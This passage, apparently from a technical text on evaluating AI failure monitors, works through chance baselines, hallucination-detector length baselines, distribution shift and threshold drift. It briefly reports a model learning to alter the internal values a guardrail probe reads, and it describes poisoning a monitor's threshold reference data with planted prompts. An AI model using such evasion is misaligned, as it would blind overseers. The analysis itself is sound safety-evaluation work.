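Take a monitor with a detection rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and let failures become ten times rarer.

| Prevalence | Precision | Precision at chance | Precision relative to chance | AUROC at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 10% | 4.0 times | 0.5 |
| 1% | 5.7% | 1% | 5.7 times | 0.5 |

As in the earlier example, precision falls although neither error rate has changed. Its chance value falls by a larger factor, so precision is a higher multiple of chance at the lower prevalence, even though about 94 in 100 alarms are then false.

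*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) uses the precision formula to predict how the whole precision-recall curve changes with prevalence. Williams trained a classifier on simulated data, measured its curve on 5,000 cases of each class, and calculated what the curve should be with a tenth as many positive cases. The curve he then measured was close to the prediction. He also discusses a rescaled precision called precision gain, which equals 1 − F/D. It is zero at chance and 0.83 for the monitor above at either prevalence.

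Sources disagree about whether it is a fault that the AUPRC's chance level changes with prevalence. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts it as a drawback. Others recommend the AUPRC for rare failures because it gives lower, less flattering numbers than the AUROC. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects that reason because choosing between models depends on how a measure ranks them, which has little to do with the size of the number. An AUPRC means little without the prevalence. For example, a value of 0.2 is chance when 20% of cases are failures, but twenty times chance when 1% are.

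### Random alarms at the same rate

The detection rate expected by chance equals the share of cases flagged, so an operator can change it without noticing. Suppose a chance monitor flags 5% of cases in March and 20% in April because someone lowered the threshold or the traffic changed. Its detection rate rises from 5% to 20%, and a report that lists only the failures caught will show four times as many.

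The comparison therefore has to be with random alarms at the same rate. Subtracting the flag rate from the detection rate gives the share of failures caught beyond chance:

D − q = (1 − π)(D − F).

When failures are rare, this is almost the same as the detection advantage.

A monitor with real skill can mislead in the same way. Suppose there are 100 failures each month. In March the monitor flags 5% of cases and catches 20 failures, where random alarms would catch 5. In April it flags 30% and catches 35, where random alarms would catch 30. It has caught more failures, but the number beyond chance has fallen from 15 to 5. That number also depends on where along its curve a monitor operates, so the drop alone does not show that the April monitor is worse. A better test is to keep the March rule and add random alarms until 30% of cases are flagged. The March rule catches 20 failures, and the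 random alarms flag about 26% of the remaining cases, which catches about 21 of the other 80 failures. The total is about 41, compared with 35 in April, so if the cases are otherwise alike in the two months, the operator would have done better to keep the March rule and add random alarms.

### Alarms over time

Some alarms cover a stretch of time instead of a single case. For example, an operator might put a service under closer review for a few hours when something looks wrong. Earthquake alarms also cover stretches of time, and Molchan and Keilis-Borok (2008), in *Earthquake Prediction*, describe a plot for evaluating them, known as the error diagram or Molchan diagram. It shows the share of events missed on the vertical axis and the share of time under alarm on the horizontal axis. A forecaster who never raises an alarm is at the top left, and one who keeps the alarm on permanently is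 at the bottom right. Random alarms fall on the line between these corners, where the two shares add up to one, and strategies that do better than chance lie below it.

A monitor's efficiency is one minus the share of incidents it misses minus the share of time its alarm is on. It is zero for random alarms and one for perfect ones. It equals the share of incidents caught minus the share that random alarms of the same duration would catch on average. If the alarm was on for 100 of 1,000 hours and 8 of 20 incidents began in that time, the efficiency is 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3. Random alarms would have caught two incidents on average, so the monitor caught six more than expected by chance.

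The diagram is the ROC plot turned upside down, except that its horizontal axis covers all time, not only normal time. The difference is negligible for rare, brief events. Molchan and Keilis-Borok show that the best strategy is again to threshold the likelihood ratio, which here is the current rate of events, given everything the forecaster knows, divided by the long-run average rate. Keeping the alarm on whenever the current rate is above average gives the highest efficiency. If missing an event is 50 times as bad as an hour of alarm, keeping the alarm on whenever the current rate exceeds one event per 50 hours gives the lowest total loss. These results assume a stationary process.

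An alarm can perform well above chance without using any warning signs. Molchan and Keilis-Borok calculate the best efficiency for a forecaster who knows only how long ago the last event happened. The efficiency is 0.53 when the standard deviation of the intervals between events is a quarter of their average length, and 0.15 when it is three quarters. An alarm that switched on after every failure would have a similar advantage if failures came in bursts.

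*Space–Time Earthquake Prediction* (Molchan, 2010) proves that when alarms cover several places, random guesses all fall on the diagonal only if each place's alarm time is weighted by its share of events. Suppose an operator runs two services, one of which has 90% of the failures, and keeps that one under permanent alarm. The alarm misses 10% of failures and covers half of the total running time, so the unweighted efficiency is 0.4, even though the operator has learned nothing about when failures happen. With the weights, the alarm covers 90% of the total and the efficiency is zero.

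Repeated checks also change what chance looks like. If a monitor looks at an AI agent's run n times, and each look independently has a probability a of raising a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If a monitor checks a run n times, and each check independently has a probability a of raising a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − a)^n. With a = 1%, this probability is 18% after 20 checks and 63% after 100. To keep it at 1% over 100 checks, the operator would have to lower a to about 0.01%. Checks of the same run are seldom independent, because whatever caused one false alarm may still be present at the next check. Repeated checks then increase the overall false alarm probability by less than the formula predicts. Under any form of dependence, that probability is at most na.

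A chance monitor gains detections in the same way. Suppose failed runs take 100 steps, successful runs take 20, and the monitor has a 1% chance of raising an alarm at each step. It flags 63% of the failed runs and 18% of the successful ones, a detection advantage of 0.45, even though its alarms don't depend on what happens in the run. The alarms are independent of failure at each step but not over a whole run, because failed runs have more steps. An evaluator can account for this by scoring random alarms on the same runs, with as many checks per run as the monitor being tested makes.

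### Sampling error around chance

On a finite test set, a chance monitor rarely falls exactly on the diagonal. If it flags a fixed number of cases, the number of failures among them follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. In the invented example of ten cases, five were failures, and three of the monitor's four alarms were correct. Four random alarms would include two correct ones on average. There are 210 ways to choose four cases out of ten, and 55 of them include at least three failures, so random alarms do at least as well as this monitor 26% of the time.

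A permutation test answers the same question for any measure. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) applies it to a classifier's error rate, and the steps for a monitor's AUROC are the same:

1. Calculate the AUROC with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels "failure" and "normal" among the cases, leaving the scores where they are.
3. Calculate the AUROC again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the AUROC is at least as high as the real one.

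With only ten cases, we can check every possible labeling. There are 252 ways to assign the five failure labels, and 19 of them give an AUROC of 0.80 or more. The p-value is 19/252, or 0.075, so even an AUROC of 0.80 would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

When there are few cases, the p-value cannot fall below a certain minimum. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) gives this minimum as 1/M, where M is the number of possible relabellings. For two failures among five cases, M is 10, so even a perfect ranking cannot produce a p-value below 0.10.

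Adding normal cases to a test set helps little if failures stay scarce. Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases, 100 of them failures, and a chance monitor flags 500. It catches 5 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, and catches ten or more about 3% of the time. The Space Weather Prediction Center's *ROC (Receiver Operating Characteristic) curves*, which evaluates US forecasts of solar flares, lists the number of flares beside each plot because the diagonal is a less reliable guide when there are few flares.

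The right way to run a permutation test depends on the claim being tested. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes two versions for a classifier trained on half the data and tested on the other half. Shuffling the labels while keeping the classifier fixed tests whether that classifier differs from chance, while training a new classifier after every shuffle tests whether the training method can find one that does. A developer who tried twenty monitors and reported the best should likewise repeat the selection after every shuffle. If all twenty were at chance and their results were independent, the probability that at least one would pass a 5% test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Cases can also depend on each other, as when many come from one user. *Beyond Perfect Scores* shuffles labels between whole groups of cases, so that many cases from a few users are not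 treated as a large independent sample.

### Trivial features as a stricter baseline

A monitor that beats random alarms has some information about failures, but a much simpler feature, such as the length of the answer, might provide the same information. A developer can check by scoring that feature on the same cases.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) did this for hallucination detectors. Two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered about 11,600 factual questions from three data sets. GPT-4o mini graded the answers and counted refusals as hallucinations. Most of the detectors and two of the three length scores use ten sampled answers to each question. The table gives average AUROCs over the three data sets.

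| Score | What it measures | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | how much the sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | how improbable the answer's words were to the model | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalised entropy | uncertainty over the samples, adjusted for length | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| EigenScore | how much the samples differ in the model's internal states | 0.747 | 0.694 |
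| Effective rank | how many dimensions the internal states take up | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of the samples | | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the lengths | | 0.751 | 0.610 |

On Mistral, mean length beat four of the five purpose-built detectors. On Llama it beat only effective rank, though the standard deviation of the lengths also beat EigenScore. *The Illusion of Progress* concludes that length can rival or exceed sophisticated detectors, including semantic entropy. Its averages support this less well for semantic entropy, which beat every length score on both models. The best length score on Llama is also the worst on Mistral, so a developer would have to know in advance which one to use. Even so, 0.713 is a much harder baseline for a new detector to beat on Mistral than 0.5.

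Part of some detectors' performance may come from answer length. The correlation between EigenScore and answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. These correlations don't prove that the detectors rely on length, because the scores of a detector that found hallucinations by other means would also correlate with length if hallucinated answers were longer.

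The marking method can also make marks depend on answer length. Many earlier evaluations used ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and gives long answers low scores even when they are correct. A detector that responds to length can then predict the mark without detecting whether the answer is wrong. When Mistral answered one of the data sets without example answers in the prompt, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.873 when ROUGE marked the answers and 0.669 when GPT-4o mini marked them.

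Comparing answers of similar length can show what a detector adds beyond length alone. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides answers into four length bands of equal size and calculates the AUROC in each. Its detector, the Latent Critic, scores between 0.955 and 0.980. Length could hardly explain these scores in the narrower bands, but the top band is less conclusive because it runs from 174 to 854 characters. Among the longest tenth of answers, the AUROC was 0.865, but this group had only 31 answers and the margin of error was 0.08.

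Answer length can predict errors because it reflects the type of question asked. In the chest X-ray study, Wang and Li report that length alone predicts hallucinations with an AUROC of up to 0.908, but they pooled three types of question. Requests for a diagnosis drew long answers, nearly all of which contained errors, while yes-or-no questions drew short answers that were mostly right. Based on the error rates for each type, a monitor that knew only the question type would have an AUROC of about 0.91 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.86 for GPT-5.1. Much of the predictive power of length may therefore come from the mix of questions, and a monitor for such a system would have to beat chance within each type to show that it can tell bad answers from good ones.

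## When a bound still holds after deployment

The ROC envelope and the error rates at a threshold describe particular distributions, so they apply to a deployed system only while those distributions stay the same. How much must stay fixed depends on the quantity.

| Quantity | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|
| Envelope, total variation distance (TV), best AUROC | P0 and P1 |
| A monitor's own ROC curve and AUROC | how its scores rank failures against normal cases |
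| False-alarm rate at a threshold | share of normal cases that score above it |
| Detection rate at a threshold | share of failures that score above it |
| Flag rate and precision | both of those shares and the prevalence |
| Detection advantage of 0 and AUROC of 0.5 at chance | nothing |

If a monitor's score is a fixed function of its view, its score distributions stay the same as long as P0 and P1 do. However, a change can ruin the monitor without changing the envelope. Suppose a model update swapped values 1 and 4 in the four-value example. The envelope would stay the same because a new monitor could learn the swap. But the old rule, which raises an alarm on values 3 and 4, would now flag 78% of normal cases and 50% of failures.

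*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists many parts of a deployed system that can cause such changes: the prompts, the model, the retrieval system that supplies it with documents, its tools, user feedback, and the refusal policy.

### A change in prevalence alone

Failures can become more or less common while P0 and P1 stay the same. Statisticians call this prior probability shift or label shift. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves that this shift does not change the detection rate, the false-alarm rate or the AUROC. A score depends only on the view, so if the distribution of the view within each class stays the same, the distribution of the score does too.

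The flag rate changes linearly with the prevalence π. It equals F + π(D − F), where D is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and the slope D − F is the detection advantage. For the rule with D = 0.60 and F = 0.10, a rise in prevalence from 1% to 10% lifts the flag rate from 10.5% to 15%. A rise in the false-alarm rate to about 14.5%, with no change in prevalence, would have the same effect, so an operator cannot tell from the flag rate alone which has happened.

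Prior probability shift also makes a monitor's probabilities wrong. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives a correction that multiplies the odds of failure by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. If a monitor is well calibrated on a test set that is half failures, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. When only 1% of cases are failures, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, and the probability of failure is 8.3%. An operator who wants alarms only when failure is more likely than not would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99.

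### The 2005 exchange

In 2005 the journal *Machine Learning* published a dispute over how often class proportions change without other changes in the data. Researchers had recommended ROC curves partly because the curves do not change when one class becomes more common. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against relying on this property when a class contains causally relevant subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or when the class depends causally on some of the features the classifier uses.

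Their example of the latter is a golfer who plays if the weather is pleasant and she has no other commitments. Suppose weather and commitments are independent, and a classifier sees only the weather and predicts golf on every pleasant day. It never misses a day with golf, but if golf becomes more common, its false-alarm rate depends on the reason for the increase.

| | Pleasant days | Free days | Days with golf | False-alarm rate |
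|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| Better weather | 80% | 50% | 40% | 67% |
| Fewer commitments | 50% | 80% | 40% | 17% |

The share of days with golf rises from 25% to 40% in both cases, but the false-alarm rate doubles with better weather and halves with fewer commitments. A classifier that used both features would make no mistakes in any row.

Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accept this point for domains where the features cause the class (X → Y). They reply that in many others the class causes the features (Y → X). For example, an infection causes fever and coughing. As it spreads, more people have these symptoms, but the symptoms of infected people stay the same unless the organism mutates. Similarly, on a production line for fluorescent tubes, under-heated coating vapour produces defective tubes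 with abnormal test readings. Ageing heaters produce more of these tubes, but the defect looks the same. In such domains, the class proportions can change a great deal without changing the ROC curve.

They make a concession in their last example, mobile phone fraud. Fraudsters and legitimate customers are separate populations that can grow or shrink without changing their behaviour. But each contains subgroups, such as business users and teenagers among the customers, and a class may grow because one subgroup grew faster than the rest. The features of the class as a whole then change, and both error rates may change too, even though the class still causes the features.

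The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about how often the condition fails. Fawcett and Flach say it is impossible to state which type of domain is more common. Their examples show that a stable curve is plausible, but they do not measure one. The direction of cause is also only a guide to whether the condition holds. If a clinic starts testing people with mild symptoms, the infected people it sees will have less fever on average, even though the organism has not changed.

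Later work renamed the two types. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) uses "causal learning" for predicting an effect from its cause and "anticausal learning" for predicting a cause from its effect. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) matches these terms to Fawcett and Flach's X → Y and Y → X, respectively. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) explains that label shift fits the anticausal type because the mechanism that turns a class into features does not depend on how common the class is.

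### A change in the mix of subtypes

A monitor's overall detection rate can fall when the mix of failures changes, even if its detection rate for each type stays the same. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of one type of failure and 30% of another. If the two types are equally common, it catches 60% of failures overall. If the first type falls to 10% of failures and the second rises to 90%, it catches 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%.

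Normal cases also have subtypes, and the overall false-alarm rate depends on their mix. Kramár and colleagues measured false-alarm rates for their Gemini probe of 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts and 6.71% on harmless security questions. At those rates, an increase in security questions from 1% to 10% of this combined traffic would raise the overall rate from 0.76% to 1.3%.

If a developer reports the detection rate for each subtype, an operator can calculate the overall rate for any mix of subtypes. The overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest subtype rates, so the most that can be guaranteed for the monitor above is a 30% detection rate.

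*Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) points out that the ROC curve for a pooled population is not the average of its subgroups' curves, because the pooled curve applies one threshold to everyone. Asiaee and Aryan prove that the curve within each demographic group stays fixed when prevalence changes by different amounts in different groups. The pooled curve can still move, because the groups' shares of the failures have changed.

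### A change in the inputs

In an X → Y domain, the distribution of inputs may change while the probability of failure for any given input stays the same. This is called covariate shift, and it is nearly the reverse of prior probability shift.

Suppose a model fails on 10% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones, and a monitor sees only whether a question is hard. At first, half of the questions are hard. If the monitor raises an alarm on every hard question, it has a detection rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and an AUROC of 0.90. If hard questions then fall to 10% of all questions, half of the failures come from easy questions, so the detection rate drops to 50%. The false-alarm rate drops to 1.2% and the AUROC to 0.74. The monitor's probabilities, 10% and 90%, are still right for every question.

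Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, give the general formula. If m(x) is the probability of failure for input x, the detection rate in the new population is

D = (average of m(x) over all inputs, counting only those that set off an alarm) / (average of m(x) over all inputs),

with both averages taken over the new inputs. In the example this is 0.09/0.18. An operator can therefore estimate the new detection rate without new labels by reweighting old labelled cases to match the new inputs. Each old hard question would count 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times and each old easy one 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times.

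Reweighting has two requirements. The old data must contain every kind of input that now occurs, because no weight can make up for missing inputs. The probability of failure given what the operator can see must also stay the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines whether covariate shift is still covariate shift when the features contain less information. The golf example shows that it may not be. The rule linking weather and commitments to golf never changes, but for someone who sees only the weather, the chance of golf on a pleasant day rises from 50% to 80% when the golfer has fewer commitments.

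### Which description fits failures of deployed models

Wrong answers mostly fit Webb and Ting's description, because a user asks a question, the model answers, and someone then marks the answer. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) classes data as causal when the features come first and an annotator derives the label from them. If a model's error rate rises because users start asking harder questions, the wrong answers will be answers to different questions, and there is no reason to expect P0 and P1 to stay the same. In the chest X-ray study by Wang and Li, the type of question predicted most of the errors, so a different mix of questions could change a monitor's AUROC a great deal.

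Technical faults are more like the fluorescent tubes. If a faulty server garbles a model's output, more faulty servers produce more garbled output of the same kind. Detecting machine-written text is also a Y → X problem, since the author produces the text. *Causal Machine Learning* classifies the related task of predicting an author's attribute from a text as anticausal.

Harmful requests resemble phone fraud in that the user's aim shapes the prompt, so the number of attackers could in principle grow without changing the distribution of attack prompts. But attackers have subgroups, learn from each other and rewrite prompts that a monitor blocks, so the distribution is unlikely to stay fixed for long. P1 can change even when users do nothing new. If a failure is defined as a harmful request that the model would answer, an update that makes the model refuse blunt requests removes those requests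 from P1 and leaves the politely worded ones.

For most kinds of failure in deployed models, a change in the failure rate is a reason to measure the monitor's error rates again. Fawcett and Flach argue that the ROC curve can stay fixed when the failure rate changes, but their argument is strongest for faults that arise outside the model and look the same each time.

### New kinds of failure

A new kind of failure may not resemble anything in the calibration data, so the monitor's detection rate for it is unknown. Suppose this kind makes up 20% of all failures, and the monitor catches 60% of the old kinds. The overall detection rate is then 0.8 × 60% = 48% if the monitor catches none of the new failures, and 48% + 20% = 68% if it catches all of them.

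The envelope can also rise or fall. If the new failures have the same distribution as normal cases, TV in the four-value example falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and no monitor with the same view can distinguish those failures from normal cases. If the new failures always produce a previously unseen fifth value, TV rises to 0.58, because an alarm on that value causes no false alarms. But a monitor trained on the first four values has learned nothing about the fifth, so whether it raises an alarm is down to chance.

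The monitored model can also cause the change. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model with a very small trained addition to its weights learned to alter the internal values a monitor was reading. This lowered the detection rate.

### How far a shift can move the limit

Suppose the normal cases in the four-value example change while the failures stay the same.

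| Value | Old P0 | New P0 | P1 | Old likelihood ratio | New likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 15 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.4 |

The old rule raises an alarm on values 3 and 4. It still catches 60% of failures, but its false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 30%. TV falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the best achievable AUROC falls from 0.809 to 0.695. The likelihood ratios keep the same order, so the old ranking is still the best one. But to get back to a 10% false-alarm rate, the operator has to stop raising alarms on value 3, which lowers the detection rate to 30%. Retraining the monitor can't improve on that unless it also gets more informative inputs.

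A general inequality limits how much TV can change. Write P0′ and P1′ for the new distributions.

1. For any event A, the new difference P1′(A) − P0′(A) equals the old difference P1(A) − P0(A), plus P1′(A) − P1(A), plus P0(A) − P0′(A).
2. The old difference is at most TV(P0, P1), and the other two terms are at most TV(P1, P1′) and TV(P0, P0′).
3. Taking the event with the largest new difference shows that the new TV exceeds the old by at most TV(P0, P0′) + TV(P1, P1′).
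4. Exchanging the old and new distributions shows that it falls short of the old by at most the same amount.

Therefore

|TV(P0′, P1′) − TV(P0, P1)| ≤ TV(P0, P0′) + TV(P1, P1′).

In the example, TV(P0, P0′) is 0.2 and P1 has not changed, so TV could have been anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. It fell to 0.3, the worst value the inequality allows.

For a fixed rule, the false-alarm rate can change by at most TV(P0, P0′) and the detection rate by at most TV(P1, P1′). These limits are of little use when the false-alarm rate has to be very low. If a new kind of traffic replaces 1% of normal traffic, TV(P0, P0′) is at most 0.01, but a monitor that flags all of the new traffic can go from a false-alarm rate of 1% to almost 2%.

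A shift can also make detection easier. If the old P0 changes to 0.80, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02 for values 1 to 4, TV rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The old rule performs no better, because values 3 and 4 are as common among normal cases as before. The operator benefits only by also raising alarms on value 2, which catches 80% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 20%, compared with at most 70% at that rate before the shift.

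### How a stable AUROC can hide a broken threshold

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when their values change and a fixed threshold flags different cases. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that any strictly increasing transformation of a model's outputs leaves its ROC curve unchanged. The table shows the effect of such a transformation on the invented example of ten cases, with the threshold kept at 0.65.

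| Change to every score | AUROC | Detection rate at 0.65 | False-alarm rate at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Halved | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaced by its square root | 0.80 | 4/5 | 2/5 |

Low false-alarm rates are especially sensitive to shifts in scores. If scores on normal inputs follow a bell curve and the threshold is set for a 1% false-alarm rate, raising every score by half a standard deviation increases that rate to 3.4%.

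A bound on a probe's error rate may stop holding after deployment because the probe reads the internal values of a model that its developer keeps updating. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* describes a test with a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate on one version of a model. On later versions, the cases kept their ranking, but the false-alarm rate drifted away from 5%. Updates to a model that had already been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, changed the rate less than updates to the raw model did.

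A change in traffic can have a similar effect even when the model stays the same. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), notes that developers often set thresholds on curated harmless prompts, which can differ substantially from what real users type. It uses "calibration transfer" to mean a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-alarm rate when the harmless prompts come from a different population. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that estimate whether a safety filter's verdict is right. On data sets held out from training, their AUROCs stayed high, but even the best calibrated model's average confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Flores and colleagues explain the gap by saying that AUROC measures an ideally calibrated version of a score, not the numbers the model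 actually returns.

Roberts and colleagues propose a drift score as a remedy. At each threshold, a monitor has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate on each of two data sets. The score is the squared distance between these two pairs of rates, averaged over all thresholds. It is zero when every threshold gives the same rates on both data sets. An operator who uses a single threshold would learn more from the change at that threshold, since the average can hide it.

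Checking a false-alarm rate takes fewer labels than checking a detection rate. If the true false-alarm rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent normal cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. An operator who finds no false alarms in 299 normal cases from the new traffic can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, though this check doesn't measure the detection rate.

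Resetting a threshold gives attackers a way to weaken the monitor if they can tamper with the reference data. With 1,000 normal cases and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores. An attacker who plants ten very high-scoring prompts among those cases can push the threshold above the scores of all the genuine cases, and the monitor will then miss more failures.

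A developer can also try to prepare for a shift. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) recommends certifying one threshold on the original data and another on data chosen to imitate the expected shift, then using the stricter of the two. In the paper's experiments, the imitation data seldom gave the stricter threshold. The precaution also depends on how well the developer guesses what will change. Like earlier reports, the paper says that guarantees of this kind need to be checked again for each deployment.

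### Worst-case bounds for unknown populations

Sometimes a developer does not know P0 or P1 but can say which distributions are possible. Suppose the developer wants a false-alarm rate of at most α for every possible P0 and a detection rate of at least d for every possible P1. These requirements must hold even for the P0 and P1 that are hardest to tell apart, so d − α can be no larger than the total variation distance (TV) between those two distributions.

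The new P0 in the table above is closer to P1 than the old one is. If either could be the true P0, no rule can guarantee a detection advantage above 0.3. To keep false alarms to 10% under both, the operator can raise alarms only on value 4. The detection rate is then 30%, even if the old P0 is the true one and a rate of 60% was available.

The hardest pair may involve a mixture of groups. Suppose one group of normal users always produces value 1, another always produces value 2, and failures produce each value half of the time. Each group has a TV of 0.5 from the failures, but an equal mixture of the two groups has the same distribution as the failures. A monitor that raises false alarms on at most 1% of each group therefore catches at most 1% of failures. If the monitor had each user's group as an input, it could raise an alarm on value 2 for users who normally produce only value 1, which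 would catch half of their failures with no false alarms.

*Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) surveys the theory of such problems, which goes back to work by Peter Huber and Volker Strassen in the 1960s and 1970s. For some sets of distributions, a single "least favourable" pair is the hardest to tell apart at every threshold. Ranking cases by that pair's likelihood ratio gives the best guaranteed trade-off over the whole set. Other sets have no such pair, and the best rule depends on the threshold.

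*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies worst-case reasoning to universities that use software to detect AI-written essays. Earlier theory compared one distribution of human text with one of machine text. But each student writes differently, and a university with only one essay from a student doesn't know that student's distribution. Garland derives three bounds from the limit that total variation distance (TV) places on any detector's advantage.

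- **Average.** If a share s of students write within a TV of δ from AI text, a detector with detection rate D has an average false-alarm rate of at least s(D − δ). With s = 10%, δ = 0.05 and D = 80%, this is 7.5%, or about 750 false accusations among 10,000 honest essays.
- **Worst case.** If no student may face a false-alarm rate above α, D is at most α plus the TV between AI text and the student whose writing is closest to it. With α = 1% and a TV of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays.
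- **Subgroup.** The average false-alarm rate in any group of students is at least D minus the TV between AI text and the pooled writing of that group.

The worst-case bound can be made stricter by replacing the student closest to AI text with the closest mixture of students, which may be much closer than any individual. This is valid because a rule that protects every student also protects every mixture of students. Garland does not claim to have found the best possible detector, and notes that the worst-case bound is not a minimax theorem in Huber and Strassen's sense.

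The bounds are sound, but their size in practice is uncertain. Garland calls the numbers illustrative but argues that they are plausible, citing among other evidence a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. The test does not show that every detector must fail this way. Garland also takes the TV between pooled human text and AI text as an upper limit on the TV for the students closest to AI. That does not follow, because pooled text can resemble AI text even if no single student's writing does, as in the example with two groups.

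Measuring the TV directly is difficult too. If a classifier separates a group's essays from AI text with accuracy a on balanced data, TV is at least 2a − 1, but the subgroup bound needs an upper limit on TV. Garland therefore recommends an audit that doesn't use TV. The university collects essays known to be human-written from each group of students and for each type of assignment, runs the detector on them and reports the false-alarm rates next to the detection rate. If the false-alarm rates differ, it sets separate thresholds. For a group whose writing overlaps with AI text, a separate threshold will reduce false accusations only by letting more AI-written essays through. The alternative is to consider more evidence, such as drafts, an oral exam or earlier work by the same student.

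The same reasoning applies to a monitor that covers many kinds of users. A single threshold with a low average false-alarm rate can still flag one group constantly. An account's history may help for the same reason that a student's earlier essays do.

### Learning a new rule when both classes shift

A developer can collect some cases from the new population and combine them with the old data, instead of protecting against every possibility. Neyman-Pearson classification minimizes misses while keeping the false-alarm rate below a limit α. Earlier results on transferring such rules assumed that P0 stayed the same. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification Under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, allow both classes to change.

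A rule's false-alarm rate may be below α on the old data but above it on the new data, and nobody knows in advance which limit on the old data corresponds to α on the new. The method first uses the new cases to find rules that look acceptable, then uses the old normal cases to discard those likely to raise too many false alarms. Finally, it uses the old failures to choose a rule with few misses from those that remain.

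Kalan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of normal cases from the new population. The limit on excess misses, compared with the best rule of the chosen type, shrinks similarly as the number of new failures grows. Both limits are tighter if the old data are informative. If the old data are uninformative or misleading, the limits are still about as good as those for the new data alone.

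The guarantee requires many labelled cases of both classes from the new population. The theorem assumes that the margin for sampling error is at most 7α/16. Even without a term for the complexity of the rules, the theorem's constants imply more than 15,000 new normal cases at 80% confidence for α = 10%, and a hundred times as many for α = 1%.

The method may work with far less data than the theorem requires. Kalan and colleagues tested it on detecting heavy rain, using old and new data from different places. They used 40 new cases of each class and between 50 and 950 old ones, with a false-alarm limit of α = 10%. When the old data were informative, the false-alarm rate stayed close to 10%, while a rule trained only on the new cases exceeded the limit by more and missed more heavy rain. When the old data were uninformative, the method did about as well as the new cases alone. The results are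 encouraging for small samples, but they come from two climate data sets and lie far outside the conditions of the proof.

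## Limits on detecting that a deployed model has got worse

Monitoring a model's overall error rate is harder than judging single cases, because the traffic to a deployed model changes all the time and most changes do no damage. A shift in traffic is harmful if it raises the error rate by more than the operator will tolerate. A good alarm goes off for harmful shifts and no others. Whether this is possible depends mainly on whether anyone checks the model's answers.

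### Why unlabelled data may reveal nothing

A monitor that sees only a model's questions and answers cannot detect that the model has got worse if the facts change but the questions and answers stay the same. For example, if the government changes a tax rate overnight, a model that answers tax questions may get the same questions as before and give the same answers, but some of those answers will now be wrong.

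1. Let x be the input and y the correct answer. Before the change, cases follow P(x)P(y|x). Afterwards they follow P(x)P′(y|x), so only the link between input and correct answer has changed.
2. The model never sees y. Its output, its confidence and its hidden states depend on x and on random choices unrelated to y.
3. Any number of unlabelled cases therefore has the same joint distribution before and after the change.
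4. Any rule that reads those cases raises an alarm with the same probability before and after, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

The total variation distance (TV) is zero for one case, and pooling a million cases leaves it at zero.

An alarm can avoid this limit by using other kinds of data, such as user complaints. Complaints about wrong tax advice, for example, carry some information about the correct answers, so the proof no longer applies to an alarm that uses them.

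### What label-free methods have to assume

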